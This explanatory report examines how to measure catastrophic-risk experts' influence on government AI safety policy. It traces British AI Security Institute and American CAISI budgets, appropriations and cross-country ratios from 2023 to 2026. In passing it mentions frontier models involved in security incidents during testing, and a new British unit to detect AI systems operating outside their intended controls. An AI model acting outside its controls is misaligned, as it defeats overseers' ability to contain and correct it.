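# Measuring catastrophic-risk experts' influence on governments through budgets, staffing, mandates and official language

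## What expert influence is and why it is measured indirectly

Since 2023, Britain, the United States and several other countries have funded public bodies that study severe risks from advanced AI. Some of the people who had called for such bodies were "catastrophic-risk experts", meaning here researchers and advisers who believe that advanced AI could cause mass casualties or escape human control, and who want governments to act on it. Nobody can observe these experts' influence on policy directly, so observers usually estimate it from indicators, which are things they can count, such as an institute's budget, its staff, its legal powers or the words in a minister's speech.

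### What the experts asked for

The best-known demand of 2023 came in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter published on 22 March by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. They also wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its supporters included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung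 and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation.

In October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) set out the fullest programme in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, citing estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. They also wanted national institutions with far more money and talent than almost any government then planned. They argued that regulators should give outside auditors deep access to the most advanced models, put the burden of proof on developers, and be prepared to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. The best reason to measure money, skilled staff and legal authority is that the experts themselves asked for them.

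In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine signatories, including China and the United States, backed its declaration on frontier AI, which meant the general-purpose models that were then the most capable. At the same time Britain turned an existing taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). A second summit met in South Korea six months later. The third, in Paris in February 2025, paid much less attention to safety. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the British defence think tank RUSI, called it a setback for the management of AI risk. Attention returned in 2026. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, and in October the British government promised its institute a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet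 Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### Epistemic communities

Political scientists were studying such groups long before AI policy existed. Their standard concept is the epistemic community, from Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need from it. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for weighing evidence, and a policy aim. Members of an interest group can also share values and a policy aim, but Haas argues that they would stay in the debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, whereas members of an epistemic community would withdraw.

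Such a community gains influence because politicians are uncertain how a problem works, though they often seek help only after a crisis or shock disrupts their habits. The specialists then explain what causes what, describe the likely results of acting and of doing nothing, and rule some options out. Their advice may change how a government sees its own interests. The experts also take posts inside ministries and advisory bodies, so their view of the problem outlasts the alarm that brought them in. Haas does not claim that this always works. Leaders sometimes seek advice to justify what they had already decided, and when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts are split, politics tends to settle the question.

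The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 looks like a clear example of a shock, and the new institutes look like the step from advising government to holding office in it. The field fits Haas's definition less well on shared knowledge. That definition centres on a shared account of causes, and Bengio and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on how extreme risks arise or how to manage them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats people in AI safety as one epistemic community, but it uses a less demanding definition based on shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It also distinguishes them from the "AI ethics" researchers who stress present-day harms. An earlier application of Haas, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), treated AI researchers in general as the community.

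Where one draws the boundary around a group of experts matters, because the same policy can count as a success for one group and a defeat for another. Lists of names do not settle who belongs. The signatories of the pause letter included a philosopher, several company founders and a former presidential candidate. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on epistemic communities had concentrated on groups of scientists, which are quite different from this mix of signatories.

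### Presence, access, resources and influence

Experts have influence when a government acts differently than it would have without them. Evidence of influence therefore has to include some idea of what the government would otherwise have done. Much of the evidence offered for influence shows only something that comes before it.

Presence means that experts hold posts or seats. For example, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for work on debate between AI systems as a safety method. But a seat guarantees little influence. According to Campos and Touzet, the hosts in Paris sidelined the 100 scientists who had agreed to deliver a report on AI risks to governments.

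Access means experts can put their case to the people who decide. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI talked to Sunak about existential risk and suggested Britain could lead an international summit, and in June he announced one. The announcement is not clear evidence of their influence because, as Ritchie and colleagues also record, a House of Lords committee had proposed a global AI summit in London in 2018.

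Resources are the money and staff that a government commits to the experts' subject. Sunak's government announced its first £100 million for national AI capability and wide adoption of AI, and only later redirected the taskforce, which held the money, towards safety.

That turn is probably the best British candidate for influence in the strict sense. In June 2023 the government put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter and warned against a rash pursuit of artificial general intelligence. Within five months the taskforce, which was meant to spread the use of AI, had become a safety institute. The announced funding stayed the same, so a budget series would not show the change. Even this case is open to doubt, because ChatGPT had already made the government's white paper of that March look dated, and Sunak wanted a global role for Britain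 anyway.

### Three ways to measure influence

Lobbying researchers have faced the same problem for longer. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) reviews three methods and finds serious faults in each. Some difficulties are common to all three. A group can try to influence officials, public opinion or appointments. It can succeed while a government is setting its agenda and leave no trace in the vote. It can also spend all its effort on preventing something worse, in which case success produces no visible change.

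Process-tracing follows a decision from what the group wanted, through its contacts with officials, to the outcome. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large companies. She concluded that it helped bring about the Single European Act because it had access to the key people, its ideas reappeared in the decisions, and the timing matched. Researchers can use the method to deal well with rival explanations in a single case. But the record usually has gaps, especially where the lobbying was private, and a strict researcher will treat a missing link as a lack of influence. Interviews are a poor way to fill these gaps because lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to deny that anyone swayed them. Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging influence. One study that Dür cites found an oil-shipping forum "not particularly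 influential" although it had blocked the compensation fund it opposed.

A researcher can instead ask participants or observers whom they credit. This is easy and covers every channel at once, but it measures reputation for influence. Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained of the other's power. In AI policy, *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) reports a discussion about bringing behavioural research into policy, in which the participants counted the spread of safety institutes and summits among the AI safety community's successes. Their view has some value because it comes from outside that community, but it is still an impression, which other observers can repeat as a finding once it is in print.

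The remaining method, preference attainment, compares outcomes with what a group wanted. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz did this for 15 legislative proposals from the European Commission. If *g* is the position a group wants, *m₀* the first position of the national ministry in charge and *m₁* the country's final position, their measure is

influence = |*g* − *m₀*| − |*g* − *m₁*|

Suppose a group wants 100 on some scale of strictness, the ministry starts at 20 and the country ends at 40. The distance from the group's goal has shrunk from 80 to 60, so the group scores 20. The method's chief weakness is that the group would score the same 20 if an election, a scandal or a rival lobby had caused the change. Simpler versions measure only how close the final outcome is to what the group wanted, so they can understate the influence of groups with extreme demands. People who ask for a halt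 to frontier training and get a testing institute end up far from their goal, though they may have moved the government a long way.

Dür expects process-tracing to understate influence and preference attainment to overstate it. He recommends using them together but admits that nobody has a rule for reconciling conflicting results. Haas similarly recommends tracing what the experts did, asking which outcomes their advice ruled out, and comparing countries and periods in which they were active with those in which they were not. That last comparison is hard to make for AI, because the shock of ChatGPT reached all governments at once and the open letters addressed them all.

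### What each indicator assumes

Tracking budgets, posts, mandates and word counts is a rough way to measure preference attainment. It compares what governments did with what experts had asked for, but doesn't identify who was responsible. Money and staff are inputs, a mandate gives a public body formal tasks and powers, and official language records what governments say. Each measure can indicate influence only if a chain of assumptions holds.

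| Indicator | Kind | What has to be true for it to show influence |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Input | The experts' case moved the government to pay; the money goes to work on severe risks; that work affects decisions |
| Staff | Input | The posts exist because of the experts' case; the people in them share the experts' beliefs; their advice reaches those who decide |
| Mandate | Authority | The experts sought the power; it covers severe risks; the body uses it |
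| Language | Expression | The speaker took the words from the experts; the words express a belief; the belief guides later action |

People skip steps most often when they infer expert influence from budgets. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* suggests that gaps in funding may affect the "relative influence" of different institutes. That may well be right, but it concerns an institute's influence compared with its peers, not whether experts influenced the government that funded it. A government could fund an institute well with or without having been influenced by experts.

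Mandates can overstate or understate influence. A body may hold a power it never uses, or get much of what it needs without one. For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said his company gave the British institute access to its models for testing before release, at a time when Britain relied on voluntary commitments from developers.

Official language is the indicator least firmly linked to expert influence, because politicians can talk about a risk without acting on it, and a count of risk words would still record a gain. Boris Johnson, as prime minister, spoke to the UN General Assembly in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race", and no policy followed directly. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models and put a version of the promise into its first legislative programme,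 but a year later it had not acted on it.

### Four tests of an indicator

An indicator may rise for reasons other than expert influence. For example, a safety budget may grow because a government is spending more on AI of every kind. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which announced the October package, puts protection from threats in the same sentence as scaling up British AI firms.

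An indicator can also change for reasons other than expert influence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts the summit speeches of two American vice-presidents, Kamala Harris in 2023 and J. D. Vance in 2025. They belong to different parties, and the election between the speeches could explain the change without any influence from experts. The British funding of October 2026 is harder to interpret because it followed the security incidents. The incidents could explain the funding on their own, but in Haas's theory shocks are what make politicians turn to experts, so the two explanations are compatible. The form of the response is more useful evidence. Experts have a stronger claim to some of the credit if a government adopts measures they had specified beforehand than if it buys more of what its security services already do.

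Some indicators lag further behind expert influence than others. A minister can change a speech overnight, but legislation takes longer: the European Parliament added general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in June 2023, and the Act took effect in August 2024. American budgets follow fiscal years that start in October. Institutions also change slowly, and Haas expects a group of advisers, once in place, to stay until a later crisis discredits it. A 2025 budget may therefore reflect a decision, and expert influence, from 2023, so comparing it with a 2025 speech may mean comparing influence at two different times.

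The British body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute within 2023, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its purpose changed along with some of the names, so the first and last figures in a series may belong to rather different organisations. Figures can also differ in currency and in the period they cover. For example, the Centre for Future Generations compares an initial British investment of £100 million with $10 million for a single American year.

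## British spending on the AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

The British government has announced four sums for UK AISI and its predecessors: £100 million in April 2023, £66 million for 2025/26, £240 million for the four years after that, and an additional £120 million in October 2026. They total £526 million. All four are plans or promises, and they cover periods of different lengths. Ministers originally intended the £100 million for something other than testing dangerous models.

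### What the £100 million was for

Sunak's government announced the £100 million for a taskforce that would help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI. "Safe" described the AI that Britain would build and use, whereas the pause letter had asked governments a month earlier to fund safety research. The taskforce turned towards safety only after Hogarth took charge in June.

The experts can claim little credit for the size of the sum, which ministers had fixed before Hogarth arrived, but much more for its use, because without them some of the money would presumably have gone on spreading AI through the economy. They redirected somewhere between nothing and £100 million, and narrowing that range would require knowing how much the original taskforce would have spent on safety anyway. Charting £100 million of safety spending in April 2023 would date the experts' success too early and credit them with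 money they did not obtain.

Later sums are better evidence, because the government gave them to a body that already worked on severe risks. In April 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran the institute, set out its spending for the coming year, including £66 million for the institute. *DSIT research and development (R&D) allocations for 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2025) describes this as "continued investment" in giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is close to what the experts had asked for. The Labour government had complained of the public finances it inherited and could have saved the money. Its decision to fund the institute may mean that the case for it had persuaded a second party, or that ministers find it easier to keep an established body than to close one.

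### The series year by year

British financial years run from April to March. Sorted by the years they cover, the four sums look like this:

| Financial year | Sum | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 and 2024/25 | £100 million, or about £50 million a year | Initial sum for the taskforce; the yearly figure is an average |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | Planned allocation |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year, £240 million in all | Four-year plan |
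| Not stated | £120 million | Addition announced in October 2026 |

Commentators often put the institute's early budget at about £50 million a year, which is £100 million averaged over two years. Spending was probably below £50 million in the first year and above it in the second, because a new taskforce has few staff to pay in its first months. If so, the rise to £66 million in 2025/26 was smaller than the 32 per cent calculated from the average.

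The increase from £50 million to £66 million outpaced inflation. Prices would have had to rise by 32 per cent in two years to cancel it, and British inflation was far lower. Inflation matters more after 2025/26, when the plan stays at £60 million a year in cash. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the Bank of England's target, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. That would be a real cut of 16 per cent from the £66 million for 2025/26, and higher inflation would make it deeper.

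None of these figures is an outturn, the civil service's term for what a department spent. DSIT (2025) warned in *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* that its numbers were a guide and might not match the outturn. The department kept the right to move money between years, reallocate it when a programme underspent, and cut back work that performed poorly. It could therefore plan to spend £60 million and end up spending rather more or less.

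The department's budget requests to Parliament do not show the institute's spending separately, because it is too small to have its own line in their main breakdowns. In its *Main Estimate memorandum 2026 to 2027*, DSIT (2026) put £1,207 million of capital spending under "other costs", a heading that includes quantum technology and life sciences. This probably includes the institute's £60 million, since the Treasury's rules class research as capital. The DSIT memorandum on the revised budget for 2025/26 has a similar table that also lacks a line for the institute. In the department's annual report for that year, DSIT (2026), the permanent secretary, Emran Mian, wrote that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, but he did not say what the testing cost.

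The budget heading that covers AI in these documents would be a badly misleading yearly indicator of concern about severe risks. It also covers broadband and the media regulator Ofcom. Its capital budget rose 89 per cent, from £238 million in 2025/26 to £451 million in 2026/27, but DSIT attributed most of the increase to public computing power and investment in British AI companies. DSIT planned to cut the institute's funding by 9 per cent in the same year.

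### What the money shows for 2025

The government dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, but continued to fund it. The £66 million followed in April, and the £240 million came in June through the Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets for several years. The June decision is better evidence that support continued after the name change. Ministers may have decided the April allocation well before the change, whereas the Spending Review came four months after it and committed money to the end of the decade.

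However, DSIT noted that the £60 million a year was meant "to maintain current operations". Only two of the nine organisations and programmes in its table were due to receive less in 2026/27 than in 2025/26. These were the AI Security Institute and the contribution to European Union programmes, where the department expected some costs to wind down. Under the same plan, the annual budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky long-term research, was to rise from £184 million to £400 million. Although the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name, it protected most of the institute's budget. But it did not plan to increase that budget as the models the institute tested became more capable.

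The press release that accompanied these plans, DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, listed £240 million for the institute among the funding that the department was confirming. Despite the title, this was neither an increase for the institute nor new money, because Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had already reported the same £240 million in the June settlement, as part of £2 billion for the government's plan to expand the use of AI. The sum is therefore included in both the AI total and the research total, and adding them counts it twice.

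The £120 million of October 2026 was also announced twice. HM Treasury announced it on 24 October, and the Chancellor, John Healey, included it in his Budget four days later. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, a report for the newspaper City AM, noted that ministers had trailed much of the package in advance. Someone who added up every announcement would count both the £240 million and the £120 million twice and get a total of £886 million for the institute, which is £360 million too much.

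### In proportion

The £66 million for 2025/26 was about 0.5 per cent of the science department's £13.9 billion research and development budget. It was half of what the department gave the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards. The share over the four-year plan is slightly lower, at 0.4 per cent of £58.5 billion.

These percentages show that the institute is small, but they are weak evidence of how ministers rank the risks of AI against its benefits, because the department's research budget also pays for satellites, weather forecasting and university science. The £2 billion for AI is a more useful comparison. The institute's £240 million is 12 per cent of it, whereas Bengio and colleagues had asked for a third. The comparison is inexact because their standard applied to research budgets, while much of the £2 billion goes on computers and companies,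 and some of the research it supports may concern safety. Even so, Britain, which has one of the best-known institutes of this kind, was planning to spend much less than the experts had wanted.

In the same Spending Review, the government set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI firms and began work in November 2025. That is about twice the institute's four-year allocation, which gives some idea of how ministers in 2025 ranked building a domestic industry against studying the dangers of AI. The comparison is inexact because £500 million is a ceiling, and part of it buys start-up shares that the state may later sell, whereas the institute cannot recover what it spends on testing models.

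In October 2026 HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million for the institute and an additional £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in promising British companies. This raised the institute's planned funding by half, to £360 million, and the fund's by 12 per cent, to up to £560 million. If the institute's funding had risen only because the government was spending more on AI of every kind, the two would probably have grown at more similar rates.

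### The abolition of the science department

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to abolish the department that had published all the yearly figures. According to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Ruth Anderson, a parliamentary secretary, told the House of Lords that the institute would belong to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). The two descriptions are compatible, because the fact sheet places that office in the centre of government and gives it core functions of the Cabinet Office.

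The fact sheet covers responsibility for the institute but not its budget. Funding normally moves with responsibility in such reorganisations. For example, when the Cabinet Office transferred its cyber security directorate to the science department in June 2025, the directorate's spending moved too. The Cabinet Office therefore probably holds the institute's £60 million for 2026/27, and the revised budgets that go to Parliament later in the financial year should confirm this.

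The institute's own figures can be continued across this break, as long as the Cabinet Office publishes them, but its percentage share of its parent department's research spending cannot. UK Research and Innovation, the agency that distributes most public research money, has moved to a new business department with its budget of £9.22 billion, and so has the Sovereign AI Unit. Dividing the institute's £60 million by its parent department's research spending would now give a share far above the earlier half a per cent, even with no increase in the institute's funding.

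The move may also disrupt the spending itself. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, said that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, and he expected three generations of frontier models in that time. Delays in hiring or signing contracts could leave money unspent in 2026/27, and that year's outturn would then look like a loss of interest even though the cause was administrative. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the abolition more generally. It considered the department's creation in 2023 a rare reorganisation with a clear logic, and most of the new arrangement a return to what had existed before.

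### The package of October 2026

The £120 million appears to be new money, because DSIT told Parliament in May 2026 that the Treasury had provided no additional funding since the 2025 settlement. HM Treasury did not say what period the £120 million covers. It gave an annual figure for another part of the same package, £10 million a year for studying the effects of AI on jobs, but stated the institute's funding as a single sum.

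The institute's yearly budget depends heavily on the period over which the new money is spread. Over the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, the institute would have £90 million a year instead of £60 million. If the money began in April 2027 and lasted until the end of the plan, it would have £100 million a year for three years. A two-year programme would double its budget to £120 million a year, after which the budget would fall back.

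Some of the increase also makes up for the standstill planned in 2025. With inflation at 2 per cent, the institute would need about £277 million over the four years to 2029/30 to maintain the purchasing power of the £66 million it had in 2025/26, but the plan gave it £240 million. If it spends the whole £120 million in that period, about £37 million will restore the 2025/26 level and about £83 million will be real growth. That is still the largest increase in the series that the government made expressly for an institute already working on severe risks.

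The same package contained £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100 million will go to a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million to medical countermeasures and better disease surveillance. It is debatable whether these sums should count as spending on catastrophic AI risk.

The case for including biosecurity spending starts from the fear that AI will help people make biological weapons, one of the main ways it could cause mass casualties. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a version of that fear as a reason for the laboratory, saying that capable AI systems could "lower barriers to harmful activity". Officials also used the AI Security Institute as a model for the laboratory's recruitment and autonomy. On this view, money that protects people from an AI-assisted epidemic is a response to the experts' warning, whether it pays for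 testing AI models or for vaccines.

However, the laboratory will mostly use AI as a tool. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Its remit covers a wide range of biological risks, only some of which AI makes worse, and it builds on an existing national strategy for biological security. After the Covid-19 pandemic, a government might well pay for such work even if it had never heard of catastrophic AI risk. The laboratory will also be an independent non-profit, separate from the institute, so its budget does not belong in the institute's spending series in any case.

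The objections are decisive for the £65 million, which would make sense even without an AI threat. The case is less clear for the £100 million, which is best reported on a separate line as spending partly prompted by AI risk. The Cabinet Office also advertised backing of "up to £300mn" for the laboratory, but up to £200 million of that is not public spending. It comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as credits for using their own models, and these commitments cost the companies less than their face value if the companies set the price.

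Koopman reports that the Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. This is less money than the laboratory received, but it is stronger evidence of catastrophic-risk experts' influence. The unit will deal with something very close to the loss of control they have warned about, and a government would probably not create such a unit unless it took that possibility seriously. However, the incidents earlier in 2026 may have done as much as any expert to convince ministers.

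The total for October 2026 therefore depends on where one stops counting:

| What is included | Running total |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £160 million |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, public money only | £260 million |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £325 million |
| Cyber defence programmes | £479 million |

The last row adds £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £24 million for the security of public services. Governments were paying for cyber defence long before anyone warned them about frontier AI, so including it would measure the security budget more than the influence of these experts. A defensible figure for new spending on catastrophic AI risk is £160 million, or £260 million if the laboratory is counted.

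## American appropriations and the comparison with Britain

Since 2024, Congress has allowed up to $10 million a year for the American counterpart of UK AISI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most budget documents call it CAISI.

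People often confuse several kinds of American budget figure. A budget request is the sum a president asks Congress to provide, and it is not binding. An authorization is a law that permits a programme and may set a spending ceiling, but does not provide money. An appropriation is a law that provides money for a fiscal year; FY2026 runs from October 2025 to September 2026. Available funds are all the money the centre can spend, including money from other sources.

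| Fiscal year | President's request | Authorization | Appropriation | Available funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | None; the request predates the centre | None | Up to $10 million | $10.0 million |
| FY2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work, including the centre | None | Up to $10 million | About $15 million with half of a loan |
| FY2026 | $150 million less for NIST research as a whole | None | Up to $10 million | $11.0 million, or about $15 million with half of the loan |
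| FY2027 | $28.0 million or $27 million | $20 million a year in a pending bill | Undecided; up to $15 million in the House bill | Temporary funding until 11 December 2026 |

### Three years at $10 million

The sum stayed the same for three years, but it came about differently each time. In January 2024 four senators asked the legislators who write spending bills for $10 million to set up the institute, according to Akin Gump's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute got the $10 million, but NIST got no extra money to cover it. In its budget slides that June, NIST (2024) described the sum as a "reprogramming" of its existing research funds, which means the money came from other NIST work. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had told a House hearing in May that budget cuts had led to a hiring freeze, and that things would be "very, very tough"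 without more money for the institute, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024).

For FY2025, the Biden administration requested $65 million for AI at the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent. Of this, $47.7 million was an increase for the institute and NIST's other work under Biden's executive order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Unveils Key AI Priorities in FY 2025 Budget Request*. In its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the request as $50 million for the institute alone. That probably overstated the institute's share, since the increase was for everything the order had told NIST to do.

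Congress extended the old spending law for all of FY2025 instead of passing a new one, as later NIST budget slides show, and the institute received $10 million again without a new decision about its funding. In May 2025, after the administration that had requested the $47.7 million had left office, a coalition letter published by the consumer group Public Knowledge (2025) still urged the House to provide that amount.

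For FY2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million. Congress rejected the cut, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The agreement it passed in January 2026 set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports.

### Several figures for one year

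"Up to $10 million" is a ceiling, so NIST could spend less in FY2026. Yet *NIST Budget Update*, by agency officials Gates and Szakal (2026), lists CAISI's starting point for FY2027 as $11.0 million, without explaining the extra million. Agencies usually adjust the base of a new request to account for pay rises and other costs, which may explain the difference.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million. It adds half of a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology, because the award was spread over FY2025 and FY2026. IFP calls the award a loan, but *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), from GSA, the agency that manages the fund, calls it an investment. If CAISI has to repay it, the award only brings forward money from the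 centre's later years. GSA also mainly wanted tools that federal agencies could use to check AI systems before adopting them, which is a narrower purpose than studying severe risks.

$10 million is the right figure for comparing what Congress decided, and about $15 million is the right one for comparing what CAISI could spend. The $11.0 million is useful mainly as the base for measuring the next request. The $55 million covers a good deal of measurement research outside the centre.

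An appropriations series leaves out support from the executive branch. In July 2024, for example, a board of government technology officials awarded the institute as much as Congress allowed it in a year.

### The FY2027 request and what Congress did with it

According to Gates and Szakal, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The Institute for Progress gives the same starting budget but puts the request at $27 million. The agency's own figure is preferable, though the difference hardly matters.

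The administration proposed this increase while seeking to cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI's budget would have grown by 155 per cent, and its share of the laboratory total would have risen from 1.3 to 3.8 per cent. General growth at NIST therefore cannot explain the request. The security incidents of summer 2026 cannot explain it either, because the administration drew up the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring.

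It is less clear whether catastrophic-risk experts can take credit for the funding. Gates and Szakal list testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats among its purposes, and the experts had certainly asked for testing. But Gates and Szakal also list the worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance", and someone who thought the risks were exaggerated could still want to fund CAISI for those reasons.

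In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee offered about half as much. Its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) provides up to $15 million for CAISI, from which NIST must also fund a grant programme for securing AI chips and verifying their location. The committee did not say how large the grants should be. If they total more than $5 million, CAISI would have less for everything else than Congress allowed it in FY2026.

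The committee had money for technology policy but chose to put little of it into testing AI models, so general austerity does not explain its decision. It gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, almost exactly what the president had requested. In the same bill, it added $215 million to the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for CAISI. The two chambers were still negotiating under a temporary funding law that expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws generally keep agencies at the previous year's rate, so CAISI entered FY2027 with roughly the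 same budget as the year before. The figures of $28 million and $15 million for CAISI are proposed amounts, not money it has received.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. Obernolte called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

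In July Obernolte repeated that CAISI would need close to $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed, without naming a sum, that it could use more resources. The bill still contained $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That was $8 million less than the president had requested for FY2027 alone. Even if Congress authorized $100 million, CAISI would have no more to spend until Congress also appropriated the money.

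### What the assigned tasks would cost

The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the tasks given to CAISI in the commerce secretary's announcement of the renamed centre and in the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers, but would leave many secondary tasks undone. An "equipped" centre, able to do all the tasks, would cost $84 million a year.

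The main tasks of the equipped version come to $52.0 million:

| Task | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI progress and run tests | $13.7 million |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |

The remaining $32 million pays for support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. Each post costs about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 for the other costs of employing someone at NIST. There is one support post for every six to ten technical ones. The think tank adds 10 per cent to the staff bill for overheads, then takes 10 per cent of the result for outside contracts and 8 per cent for computing. In millions of dollars, this gives

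annual cost = posts × 0.35 × 1.10 × 1.18

A budget of $84 million would pay for about 185 posts and $5.7 million of computing, and one of $26 million would pay for about 57 posts and $1.8 million of computing.

Computing is the weakest part of the estimate. Its cost depends on how many models the centre tests, how often and for how long, which has little to do with the payroll. The think tank points out that finding a model's limits takes a lot of experimenting with different set-ups, so testers may need far more computing without hiring anyone. The staffing estimate is more reliable and deliberately cautious, since it assumes that other agencies and outside researchers will do part of the work.

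Another drawback of using the $84 million to measure expert influence is that it covers the administration's whole list, only part of which concerns severe risks. The list includes tracking foreign adoption of AI and promoting American standards abroad. The think tank also campaigns for the money. In April 2026 it was one of 26 organisations that signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking the House for more NIST funding. By the think tank's costing, the president's request would pay for the limited centre with $2 million to spare, while the House bill would pay for a little over half of it.

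### The ratio with Britain

The Centre for Future Generations compared £100 million in Britain with $10 million in the United States, which implies that Britain spends 13.3 times as much, at $1.33 to the pound. Using Britain's yearly average of £50 million halves the ratio to 6.7.

The American fiscal year 2026 fell half in Britain's 2025/26, when UK AISI had a planned £66 million, and half in 2026/27, when it had £60 million. The average, £63 million, is about $84 million, or 8.4 times CAISI's appropriation. The Associated Press similarly put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, in a report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Adding half of the loan to CAISI's appropriation lowers the ratio to 5.6.

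American public spending is also much larger, at about $11 trillion across all levels of government in 2025, compared with about £1.35 trillion in Britain. Britain planned to spend £47 of every million pounds of public money on its institute, while the United States had about $1.40 of every million dollars for CAISI, even with the loan.

| Comparison | Britain | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
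| First announced sums | £100 million ($133 million) | $10 million | 13 to 1 |
| Early annual budgets | £50 million ($67 million) | $10 million | 6.7 to 1 |
| FY2026, appropriation only | £63 million ($84 million) | $10 million | 8.4 to 1 |
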